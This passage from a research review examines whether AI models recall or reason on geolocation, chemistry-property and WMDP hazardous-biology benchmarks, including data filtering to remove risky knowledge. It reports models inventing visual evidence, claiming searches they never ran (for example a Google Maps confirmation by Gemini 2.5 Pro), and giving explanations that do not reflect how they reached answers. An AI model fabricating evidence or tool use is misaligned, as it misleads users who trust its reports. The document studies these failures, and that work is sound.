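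| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.2 | 44.3 | 42.8 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Experts, scored against one another | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |

(The F1 scores do not follow exactly from the other two columns, apparently because the researchers calculated F1 for each explanation before averaging.)

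The four small open models scored only 4 to 11 points above the control. Their precision was lower than the control's, and their F1 scores were higher only because they mentioned more of the experts' clues. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest hit rate, but Talreja and colleagues found that its explanations consisted mostly of features that don't distinguish one place from another. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the small models, because the control had the right location while they named the wrong country for 31 to 42 percent of the scenes. Still, their explanations give little reason to think that they analyzed the picture closely.

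The large closed models did much better. Their scores were 57 to 66 percent of the way from the control's score to the experts', so they probably reported things they had seen. But GeoRC has only one control of this kind, and a stronger language model might invent more convincing reasons. A useful further control would be GPT-5, told the location but given no picture.

Strong models can invent visual evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures without attaching the pictures. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models they tested confidently described the missing pictures more than 60 percent of the time on average. These descriptions looked no different from the models' descriptions of real pictures.

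### Right answers with bad reasons

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91.2 percent of the scenes, and the three experts did so for 90.0, 96.7 and 97.3 percent. The experts' percentages are consistent with scores on the 150 scenes they had in common, and the models' with scores on all 500, so small differences mean little. With 150 scenes, the weakest expert's true rate could easily be anywhere from 84 to 94 percent.

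If models used the reasons they list to find places, models that gave better reasons should also be more accurate. This holds between small and large models, but not among the five large ones. GPT-4.1 had the best explanations of the five but the worst accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst explanations, yet only Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and all five date from 2025, so current models may explain themselves better.

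Talreja and colleagues describe four kinds of error in the low-scoring explanations, with examples but no counts:

- **Geographic misattribution** treats a feature that occurs in several countries as proof of one. GPT-5 placed an Indonesian scene in the central Philippines partly because of a wall of coral-like rocks.
- **Hallucination** is invented evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a factory in an Indian scene as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt.
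- **False tool use** is a claim to have consulted a tool that the model did not have, such as Google Maps or Google Earth.
- **Axiomatic irrelevance** is a statement that is true almost everywhere. Llama 3.2 remarked that a blue sky with white clouds was consistent with the climate of Victoria, Australia.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a plausible but misleading explanation for one scene in Ukraine. It reported blurry Cyrillic letters on a bus stop, completed them to the name of a nearby city, and wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact village and street. The model had no tools and ran no search, but it named the correct country. An investigator who trusted the explanation would think that someone had checked the address.

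### Why poor explanations do not prove recall

James Hays, who co-wrote GeoRC, thinks that the models recognize a place first and look for supporting evidence afterwards. In an interview with Georgia Tech (2026), he asked why the features that models invent so often fit the correct location. If a model invents an Italian-looking detail for a scene that is in Italy, it cannot have used that detail to find Italy. This is a good argument that the stated reasons don't fully explain how a model reached its answer, but it doesn't show what else the model used. The model might have stored that very scene, or it might have combined many real features of the picture at once, as a person may recognize an Italian street without being able to say why. Combining features in this way is world knowledge, and it would work just as well on a new photograph.

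The low scores also have explanations unrelated to recall. Many of the experts' clues are tiny, such as distant snow poles or the stripes at the end of a bridge, and Talreja and colleagues suspect that models lose such detail when they process a picture. When they shrank two pictures to 256 by 256 pixels, Gemma 3's guesses moved from North Dakota to Ukraine and from Vermont to England, although experts could still make out the power lines and road signs. Two pictures are only an illustration, and one of them also supports Hays's view. Gemma 3 cited overhead power lines as evidence first for North Dakota and then for Ukraine, so they can hardly have decided its choice between the two.

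The experts' explanations are also an imperfect standard. Experts list only some of the clues they notice and score just 56.7 against one another, so a model could give a truthful explanation and still score far below 100. The experts sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have. They also followed detailed written guidelines on what a good explanation contains, while the models got a short prompt. Nobody checked whether the experts' explanations match how they found the place.

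A model may also rely on evidence that it doesn't report. GeoRC scores only the visible answer, but many models first write out their reasoning in a separate text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 87.5 percent of such texts acknowledged a hint in the question, compared with 28.6 percent of the visible answers. A poor explanation on GeoRC could therefore leave out reasoning that the model wrote in the separate text.

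Experiments on other tasks suggest that the value of written reasoning as an explanation depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a small program to predict a model's final answer from the model's internal activity while it was still writing its reasoning. On MMLU, where most questions need recall, the program's confidence in its prediction was at least 90 percent throughout 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, an open model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its predictions improved only gradually as the reasoning went on, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning to reach its answers. World knowledge can also override a stated rule. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, asked models how much of an object must be a certain colour before they would call it that colour,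 then showed them partly coloured drawings. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60 percent of cases where the object had its usual colour, for example by calling a mostly white apple red. Human participants largely kept to their rules. If geolocation works the same way, explanations should be least reliable for places that the model knows well, but neither experiment tested this.

High scores on GeoRC are also hard to interpret. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, report an F1 of 60.3 for their system GeoSkill and call this measure "reasoning faithfulness". That would put GeoSkill above the experts. But the system started with 1,080 rules drawn from explanations by GeoGuessr champions, so its explanations would be expected to resemble theirs. Yang and colleagues also give a score of 48.9 to GeoCLIP, which matches pictures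 directly to locations and does not write explanations. These scores are probably not comparable with those of Talreja and colleagues. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and it can resemble an expert's explanation without doing so.

### When more reasoning helps

Researchers can learn more by changing how much a model reasons and checking whether its answers improve. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Where on Earth?* with EarthWhere, a benchmark of 810 pictures in two parts. The first part has 500 panoramas, and models choose the country shown in each from four options, mostly neighbouring countries. The researchers removed pictures with easy clues such as flags, distinctive shop signs and number plates. The second part has 310 frames from online videos in which people work out a location. For most of these, models have to name a street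 or town or give coordinates.

More reasoning barely changed how often models named the right country. When Qian and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from medium to high, o3 improved by 1.3 percent and GPT-5 got worse by up to 2.5 percent. These changes amount to about a dozen questions at most and could be due to chance. Web search did not help either, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.2 percent. In one case, GPT-4o found the right country without search but overlooked the trees and fences when it could search. Qian and colleagues conclude that the task needs little reasoning because the pictures contain few clues to reason about. The results are consistent with a task that depends mainly on recognition, but medium effort already includes some reasoning, which may have been enough.

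Reasoning helped more with finding streets and towns. Raising effort from low to medium increased scores for written place names by 14 percent on frames from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, and by 6 percent on frames from YouTube. High effort brought no further gain on average. The YouTube figure is uncertain because only about 26 of those frames have a place name as the answer. Small numbers also limited Di Gisi and colleagues' comparison of prompting styles.

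The benefit of web search is clearer. All six models that Qian and colleagues tested with and without it did better with search on the 96 YouTube frames that had coordinates as the answer. On average, they placed 57 percent of the frames within one kilometre of the right location with search and 47 percent without. Search may have supplied facts that the models lacked. But the frames come from public videos that reveal the location, so a search could also have led to the answer itself.

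EarthWhere also measures whether models use the right clues. Annotators confirmed 861 visual clues from the videos, and a judge checked which of them appeared as evidence in each model's reasoning. The "thinking score" runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to clues that narrow the location more. Its correlation with answer quality ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 across models. Even at 0.39, the score accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in answer quality.

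A model's visible explanation can leave out a lot. With low reasoning effort and web search, GPT-5 scored 82 percent on the YouTube place names, but its thinking score was only 0.18. The smaller o4-mini scored 64 percent with a thinking score of 0.74. Someone who judged the two models by their visible reasoning would have wrongly picked o4-mini as the better geolocator. Qian and colleagues point out that OpenAI shows only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning.

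### Hiding the clues that a model cites

Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones also matters to people who want to hide where they live. Talreja and colleagues suggest that better explanations could help these people see which details to cover up. This works only if the model can't find the place without those details. If a model cites a street sign but can also identify the place from the roofs and hedges, blurring the sign will not hide the location.

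Researchers could test this by blurring everything that a model cites and asking it again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the evidence it gave. They would also have to blur equally large parts of the picture that the model did not mention, since any damage to a picture can change the answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) describes a related experiment on models that mix pictures and text in their reasoning. Altering the written steps changed the answers considerably, but altering the visual steps barely changed them, so the answers depended much more on the written reasoning than on the visual evidence that was supposed to support it.

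## Chemistry questions with the familiar clues removed

A model can answer many chemistry questions by recalling a number from a table. To test whether it can also estimate a property, testers can disguise a familiar question until the model no longer recognizes it, or write new questions whose answers aren't in any database.

### How a molecule becomes a string of letters

Language models usually receive molecules as SMILES strings. SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) is a notation from the 1980s that lists a molecule's atoms in order, following the bonds between them. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, is CCO, two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen atom. The notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms because the reader can work out where they go. Round brackets mark side branches, and a pair of matching digits marks the two atoms that close a ring. Vanillin, the main flavour of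 vanilla, is COc1cc(C=O)ccc1O. The lower-case letters stand for atoms in an aromatic ring, an especially stable kind of ring.

One molecule has many valid strings. Ethanol is CCO or OCC, depending on which end the writer starts from, and a chemist can also write vanillin with capital letters and explicit double bonds, as COC1=CC(C=O)=CC=C1O. Chemistry software chooses one standard string per molecule, called the canonical string. A model has probably seen the canonical string of a well-known molecule much more often than the alternatives.

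Suppose a user asks how well CCCCCCO, an alcohol with six carbon atoms, dissolves in water. The model may have stored the measured value. It may also start from the facts that ethanol mixes with water in any proportion and that alcohols dissolve less well as their carbon chains get longer, and estimate that this one dissolves only slightly. Such an estimate also works for molecules nobody has measured.

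### Six levels of disguise

In 2026, Matthias Busch and colleagues tried to separate the values that models remember from those they estimate. They tested nine models, three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, on three public datasets from before 2018. The datasets were old enough to have entered the models' training data. One gives solubility in water, another gives lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in oily substances rather than water), and the third gives atomization energy (the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms).

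In the main experiment, a model got 1,000 molecules with their values as examples and then had to predict the value for another molecule. Busch and colleagues used 150 test molecules per dataset and wrote the prompt in six versions, which they call blinding levels. For solubility, the levels were:

| Level | What the prompt calls the property | Values | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log solubility | Original | Names and SMILES |
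| 2 | A property related to solubility | Rescaled | Names and SMILES |
| 3 | A molecular property | Original | Names and SMILES |
| 4 | A molecular property | Rescaled | Names and SMILES |
| 5 | A sample property | Original | Disguised strings |
| 6 | A sample property | Rescaled | Disguised strings |

At levels 5 and 6, the prompt did not mention chemistry, and other symbols replaced the letters and digits of the SMILES strings. For example, c1ccccc1, a plain ring of six carbon atoms, became araaaaar.

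The researchers rescaled the values by reversing their sign and then stretching or squeezing them to run from 0 to 100. The solubility dataset uses the logarithm of moles per litre, so a value of −1.5 means about 0.03 moles per litre. If the values in a dataset run from −8 to 2, reversing the sign turns −1.5 into 1.5 and makes the range −2 to 8. Since 1.5 is 3.5 units above the bottom of this 10-unit range, its rescaled value is 35. Rescaling reverses the order of the molecules but keeps the relative distances between them, so a method that learns only from the examples should do as well as before. A model that has stored −1.5 can no longer get the right answer by repeating it.

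The levels are meant to separate four capabilities:

- **Verbatim retrieval** is repeating a stored value, a case of item memorization. Rescaling should prevent it.
- **Knowledge of the property** includes facts such as the effect of a long carbon chain on solubility. A model should find this harder to use if it doesn't know which property it is predicting.
- **Chemical learning from examples** means finding patterns in the supplied molecules with the help of general chemical knowledge. Disguising the strings should prevent it.
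- **General learning from examples** means finding patterns in the strings as if they were meaningless symbols. It should be all that remains at level 6.

### Testing whether the models had stored the numbers

Busch and colleagues first tested the models without giving examples or disguising anything. They named the dataset in the prompt and told the model that it knew the dataset very well, to give recall the best chance. They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured values, which is 1 if the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

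Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reached correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 for solubility and 0.38 to 0.47 for lipophilicity. For atomization energy, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.55, while the other eight models scored between −0.31 and 0.11.

A high correlation can come from stored values or from good estimates, so the researchers also checked the answers digit by digit. If the true value is 3.47, a model that estimates may get the 3 right, but it then has only about a one in ten chance of getting the 4 right. A model that has stored the value should get every digit right.

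This check needs controls to show that it detects recall when it occurs and only then. As positive controls, Busch and colleagues used 41 atomic weights and 45 boiling points from the English Wikipedia, which were almost certainly in the training data. As a negative control, they used a dataset on how strongly compounds act against viruses, released in 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. The table gives the results for all nine models together.

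| Dataset | First three digits right | Second digit right when the first was | Third digit right when the first two were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 95.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Boiling points | 42.2% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| Solubility | 0.33% | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.33% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Atomization energy | 0.16% | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Antiviral data from 2025 | 0.13% | 9.3% | 11.3% |

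The models clearly recalled atomic weights and many boiling points, but on the three older benchmarks their digits were right about as often as on data they could not have seen. The 17.8 percent match rate for atomization energy is a little high because some second digits are unusually common in that dataset. If the models had recalled the values, the third digit would have been right more often too.

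This is strong evidence that the models did not repeat the benchmark values digit for digit, but they may still have remembered some values roughly. A model might also have stored a solubility in grams per litre and converted it, and rounding could then make the result differ slightly from the benchmark value. Busch and colleagues say that their check cannot rule out approximate recall.

They suspect that the way a value was published matters more than its age. Boiling points appear as plain text on many independent web pages, while the benchmark values circulate mostly as separate data files. If they are right, models are most likely to have memorized the properties that are easiest to find with a search engine. Model size also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 75 percent of the boiling points correctly to three digits, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5 nano.

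The antiviral dataset also comes close to testing models on facts absent from their training data. The median correlation between predicted and measured potency across the nine models was 0.37, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.69. The models could not have memorized these measurements, so they must have inferred something from what they knew about chemistry or related compounds. Although they had some ability to rank the compounds by potency, their predictions were typically on the wrong scale, and guessing the average for every compound would have given smaller errors.

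### What changed when the clues disappeared

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest results without examples, reached these correlations with 1,000 examples:

| Level | Solubility | Lipophilicity | Atomization energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 6 (everything hidden) | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

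Solubility predictions hardly got worse, and predictions of atomization energy showed no clear trend. For lipophilicity, the correlation fell by half between level 1 and level 6. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals (0.62 to 0.81 at level 1 and 0.22 to 0.48 at level 6) don't overlap. Eight of the nine models did worse on lipophilicity at level 6 than at level 1.

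Hiding only the property's name made no consistent difference. Busch and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested boiling points at the same levels. At level 1, when a model got the first digit of a boiling point right, it also got the second right 87 percent of the time. At level 3, without the property's name, the figure was still 83 percent. The models apparently recognized the numbers as boiling points from the example values and then recalled the answer.

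Rescaling did not reliably prevent recall either. At level 2, the same figure fell to zero for GPT-5 mini but was still 74 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two Gemini models probably recalled the original boiling point and worked out the conversion from the examples. Only the disguised strings brought the nine models close to chance, with 18 percent at level 5 and 13 percent at level 6. A disguise that works on a weak model can thus fail on a strong one, and more disguises may fail on newer models.

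A high score that survives blinding, as with solubility, may not be a sign of robust reasoning, though an earlier version of the paper treats it as one. In the researchers' own baselines, a simple statistical formula that uses only the count of each character in the SMILES string reached 0.89 for solubility and 0.90 for atomization energy after 1,000 examples. Swapping each symbol for another leaves these counts unchanged, so a model could keep most of its accuracy at level 6 with hardly any understanding of molecules. For lipophilicity, the same formula reached only 0.40, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro with everything hidden.

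A further control gives better evidence that the models learned from the examples. For the solubility data, Busch and colleagues replaced the simple rescaling with a wave-shaped curve, which gives the same new value to several very different solubilities. Remembering the true solubilities would then have given a correlation of only about 0.19. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached correlations between 0.63 and 0.75, compared with 0.49 for a standard method that averages the values of similar molecules.

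### When examples made the predictions worse

Busch and colleagues also report a conflict between the models' prior knowledge and the supplied examples. Correlations were lower with 60 examples than with none in 19 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and higher with 1,000 examples than with 60 in 21 of 27. The researchers attribute this pattern to wrong expectations that many examples can override but a few cannot.

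The most striking case is Gemini 2.5 Flash on atomization energy. With 1,000 examples, its correlation rose from about 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6, so hiding information made its predictions much better. The models' prior assumptions about this dataset were wrong. Its values run from about −500 to −2,500, but without examples the models often answered with numbers around 100 or with the wrong sign.

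The explanation is plausible, but the dip at 60 examples could have another cause. The prompt without examples only requested a number, while the prompt with examples included instructions to find similar molecules and calculate a weighted average of their values. Sixty molecules may not include a close match, and without one this method would give a poor answer even if the model had no wrong expectations. The tests with and without examples also used different sets of molecules.

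Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement is ambiguous too. Rescaling turned large negative numbers into numbers between 0 and 100, which a language model may handle better. Almost all of the gain had appeared by level 4, where the model could still read the molecules' names and structures. Busch and colleagues accept that the scale of the numbers matters and suggest rescaling to improve predictions.

### A disguise can also make the task harder

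If a model does worse on a disguised question, it may have relied on recall to answer the original. But the disguise may also have kept it from using relevant knowledge or made the question harder to read. For lipophilicity, the digit check makes verbatim recall unlikely, so the fall from 0.72 to 0.35 probably has one of the other two causes. The earlier version of the paper suggested contamination or shallow shortcuts.

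To find out how much harder a disguise makes a task, researchers can apply it to data that the model has never seen. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, did this with tables of data instead of molecules. They showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce parts of five popular tables word for word, then compared these with five tables for which they found no sign of memorization. The models had to predict one column from the others, such as whether a passenger on the Titanic survived, after seeing 20 examples. GPT-4's accuracy on two of the tables was:

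| Disguise | Titanic passengers (memorized) | US incomes from 2022 (not memorized) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 78% |
| Irrelevant digits changed, names removed | 82% | 78% |
| Columns reworded, numbers rounded | 80% | 77% |
| Columns called X1, X2 and so on, all numbers rescaled | 65% | 57% |

The two mild disguises lowered accuracy on the memorized table but barely changed it on the other, which is good evidence that memorization had raised the original score. The strongest disguise lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 20 percentage points even on the table it had not memorized. Bordt and colleagues found a similar pattern on most of the other tables, and attribute the loss to the model being unable to apply its world knowledge. For example, a model that knows income tends to rise with education cannot use that fact if the education column is called X3.

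Levels 5 and 6 of the chemistry study resemble the strongest disguise. Busch and colleagues ran the levels on the three benchmarks and both positive controls, but not on the antiviral data. If the models' accuracy on the antiviral data also fell sharply at level 6, a similar fall elsewhere would be weak evidence of recall.

Experiments with rewritten SMILES strings give more direct evidence that unfamiliar notation can lower scores by itself. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, asked models to count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 89 percent of these questions correctly with canonical strings, but did substantially worse with random strings for the same kinds of molecule. Nobody publishes lists of such distances, so the model probably did better because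 it could read the usual notation more reliably, not because it had stored the answers.

Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, found the same effect more widely. They wrote 5,111 questions about 849 molecules, such as how many rings a molecule has and which atoms belong to them, and used software to calculate the answers from the structures. The best of the 38 open models they tested answered 47.5 percent correctly. The ten best models all lost accuracy when the researchers rewrote the strings representing the molecules, although the molecules and the correct answers stayed the same. Bartmann and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns in the notation. This is a weakness, but it is different from having memorized the answers.

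Notation also affects how well models predict molecular properties. In *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs*, Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) compared five ways of writing the same molecules and found that four models did better with systematic chemical names or InChI notation than with SMILES. They suggest that these forms may be more common in training data or may split more conveniently into tokens. Changing the values to be predicted can also affect performance. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (2026) reports that models predicted molecular weight almost perfectly but did worse when researchers applied nonlinear formulas to the weights. Conventional machine-learning methods handled the changed values better.

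Testers can check whether a model has understood a disguised task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) pairs each altered task with a much simpler question about the same alteration. For addition in base 9, the simpler question is which number comes after a given one. A model that gets this wrong may not have understood the new rule, so its failure at addition is weak evidence about its reasoning. For disguised molecules, a tester could ask which of two strings contains more copies of a given symbol.

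### Questions that no database can answer

New questions avoid many of these problems because the tester can leave molecules in their normal notation. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents 203 new questions, mostly in organic chemistry, whose answers a chemist cannot look up directly with a search engine or in professional databases such as SciFinder and Reaxys. The questions are grouped into 50 bundles, and models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Typical tasks are to predict the product of a reaction, give its SMILES string and explain why a small change in the starting material leads to a different product.

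The two example bundles in the paper begin by stating a relevant principle, such as how metal ions make a certain type of bond more reactive, so they are partly open-book. A model that fails such a question may have lacked other facts it needed, but not the stated principle.

Hu and colleagues collected eight answers to every question from each of ten models. The main score, scope, is the share of available points a model earned. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 27.8 percent, followed by GPT-5 with 21.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 came last with 11.6 percent. Human experts scored 36.3 percent. The newest of these models date from late 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

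A separate depth score rewards models that complete a whole line of reasoning. It applies to 23 of the bundles, in which the questions build on one another and become harder. If a model earns *s* points in a bundle and completes a share *ω* of it, its depth score for the bundle is:

depth = 2 × *s* × sin³(π*ω*/2)

In a bundle worth 6 points, a model that completes half earns 3 points for scope and about 2.1 for depth, while one that completes everything earns 6 for scope and 12 for depth. Across the benchmark, depth scores ranged from 2.1 to 10.7 percent. Even perfect answers would score well below 100 percent for depth, because the researchers divided depth points by twice the total points of all 50 bundles, although only 23 bundles can earn them.

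The grading may also have lowered the scope scores. Another language model graded the written explanations, with instructions to give no credit for concepts absent from both the question and the reference answer, "even if they are chemically true". A model that added a correct but unexpected detail could therefore lose all its points.

To find out why models fail, Hu and colleagues added 50 simple questions that each test a single skill. The answers are in databases, and people with the usual software get nearly all of them right. Models with a reasoning mode answered about 90 percent of the questions on properties correctly, and the two without it about 76 percent. Accuracy ranged from 44.5 to 78.8 percent for converting a compound's common name into its systematic name, and from 29.4 to 56.6 percent for converting common names into SMILES strings.

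Hu and colleagues conclude that reading and writing SMILES is the main bottleneck. Questions that require a SMILES answer account for about 82 percent of the variance in the models' total scores. But these questions often require a model to work out the product of a reaction and then write it correctly, and the score does not show which step went wrong. Writing seems to be part of the problem, since models often failed simple questions that had no reaction to work out. Even there, a model may have failed because it didn't remember the compound's structure. Asking for the same answer in both words and SMILES would help to separate writing errors from these other causes.

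They also call calculation and counting the one exception to the models' weakness, because it depends little on molecular structure. Their results support this only for some models, since seven of the ten did better on questions that link structure to properties than on calculation. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.8 percent on calculation and 39.6 percent on structure and properties, but GPT-5 scored 27.5 and 45.0 percent.

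ChemInsight uses questions that were absent from the models' training data, as were the answers, as far as could be ensured. The models had still learned the general methods of organic chemistry from textbooks and exercises, and they would also have those methods in real use. The low scores are good evidence that these ten models were unreliable at multi-step problems with unfamiliar answers. They are much weaker evidence of how the models would perform for a user who wants a known property of a known compound, which some question sets on hazardous chemistry ask for. For that user, the 90 percent score on simple property questions and the recalled boiling points are more relevant.

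## Question sets on hazardous biology and chemistry

Someone who wants to misuse biology or chemistry needs many facts that are already in published papers. Several question sets test whether a model knows such facts. These tests are meant to measure recall, so the main concern is that a model may pick the right option without knowing the fact. For one set, researchers removed the relevant texts from the training data, retrained the same kind of model from scratch and compared the scores.

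### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an average score of 25 percent. The 1,273 biology questions cover facts close to those needed to make biological weapons, but the facts are meant to be harmless on their own, so researchers can share the questions freely. The assumption is that a model that knows these neighbouring facts well probably knows some of the dangerous ones too.

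O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that the biology part measures factual knowledge, while real misuse may also require other skills, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

WMDP's questions ask about harmless facts as a stand-in for related dangerous ones. A model that has memorized the answer key has learned only harmless facts from it, and its score is no longer good evidence of whether it knows the dangerous ones. The questions have been online since 2024, so newer models may well have seen them.

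### Correct answers that stand out

O'Brien and colleagues found that a program that always picks the longest option gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. Question writers probably add detail to the correct answer to make it strictly true, and take less care with the wrong ones. A model that scores 50 percent may therefore know hardly any of the biology.

The researchers looked for such clues with an answer-only control, in which they gave three open models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.7 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 percent. A model that had memorized the test might recognize the options, so contamination could in principle explain these scores. But Llama 3.3, which scored highest, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out.

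All three models correctly answered 405 questions, or 32 percent of the biology part, without seeing the questions themselves. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the models were probably using many of the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405, which left 868 questions.

This repair is incomplete. The three models' scores imply that they would still get 27 to 34 percent of the remaining 868 questions right without reading them. Llama 3.3's 34 percent is well above chance. The control can also remove good questions. If three of the four options are false statements about biology, a model that knows the subject may pick out the true one without seeing the question.

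The second repair hides the options instead, so the model cannot compare them with one another. The model gets only the question, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to the text of each possible answer. They adjust for length, because longer texts tend to be less probable, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that need visible options, such as those where one option is "all of the above", leaving 1,076.

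Both repairs lower the scores of well-known small models considerably:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 other questions | 1,076 questions, options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |

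Llama 3.1 loses 26 points between the first column and the last, but guesswork doesn't account for all of them. When the options are hidden, a model that knows the fact can still lose the point because it assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer with more familiar wording. As measures of knowledge, the scores in the first column are probably too high and those in the last column too low.

### Training the same model without the facts

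O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models from scratch to find out what a model can do without these facts. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. Training used 550 billion tokens of text, 500 billion in a main stage and 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific papers and exam-like material.

The WMDP team had also assembled 24,453 scientific papers on the risky topics, including the papers behind the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 specialist terms from many of these papers. A program then searched every document in the training data and flagged as suspect any that contained at least two of the terms.

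The strong filter removed every suspect document, or 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage and 9.4 percent in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed the suspect documents to a small classifier trained to tell risky papers from ordinary biology, and removed only 5.0 percent of that stage's documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text a second time, so that every model trained on the same total amount.

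| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| 868 other questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models' score of 40 percent on the full set overstates how much of the knowledge they kept. With the options hidden, they were at chance. On the 868 questions they scored 34 to 35 percent, about what Llama 3.3 would get without reading the questions. Most or all of their remaining success could therefore come from clues in the options.

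Filtering did little damage to scores on general tests, which cover common sense, reading and MMLU's exam questions. The weakly filtered model did slightly better on these tests than the unfiltered one. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

The filtered models might instead have done badly because the filter also removed multiple-choice exams, leaving them with less practice at the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on about 99,000 more documents with multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points. The gap is also unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The researchers trained models with two other combinations of filters, and all four filtered models scored 34 to 37 percent on the 868 questions and 24 to 27 percent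 with the options hidden.

On labelled test documents, however, the filter's list of terms caught 98 percent of the risky ones, though only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were risky. The models therefore lost much related but harmless biology along with the risky papers. Some of the drop may come from missing background that would have helped them work out an answer.

The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after the researchers had retrained them on about 300 million tokens of the risky papers.

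### Supplying the missing passage

The next experiment tested whether the filtered models could use the facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the risky papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They also told Claude to avoid making the correct answer the longest. Each model took the test both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract provided.

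EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that led the project, reports that the filtered model scored close to chance closed-book and nearly as well as the unfiltered model open-book. A small gap remained open-book, perhaps because the best answers draw on both the passage and stored knowledge.

This is unusually direct evidence about recall. In the geolocation and chemistry tests, researchers had to infer what a model had stored from how it behaved, because nobody outside the company knew what was in the training data. Here the researchers chose the training data themselves, and the models differed only in whether it included the risky texts. EleutherAI argues that this allows a causal claim. Models trained without the texts could not answer the questions closed-book but could answer them when given the right passage, so they had mainly lacked the facts.

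The open-book result is weaker evidence about reasoning. If a layperson can find the answer in an abstract, the test mostly measures reading comprehension. Even that is uncertain, because the instructions to Claude also called for questions that need deep understanding and solid background knowledge. The experiment therefore does not show whether a filtered model could combine facts from several papers or notice a flaw in a procedure. The model was also always given the right passage, whereas a search tool may return useless or contradictory pages.

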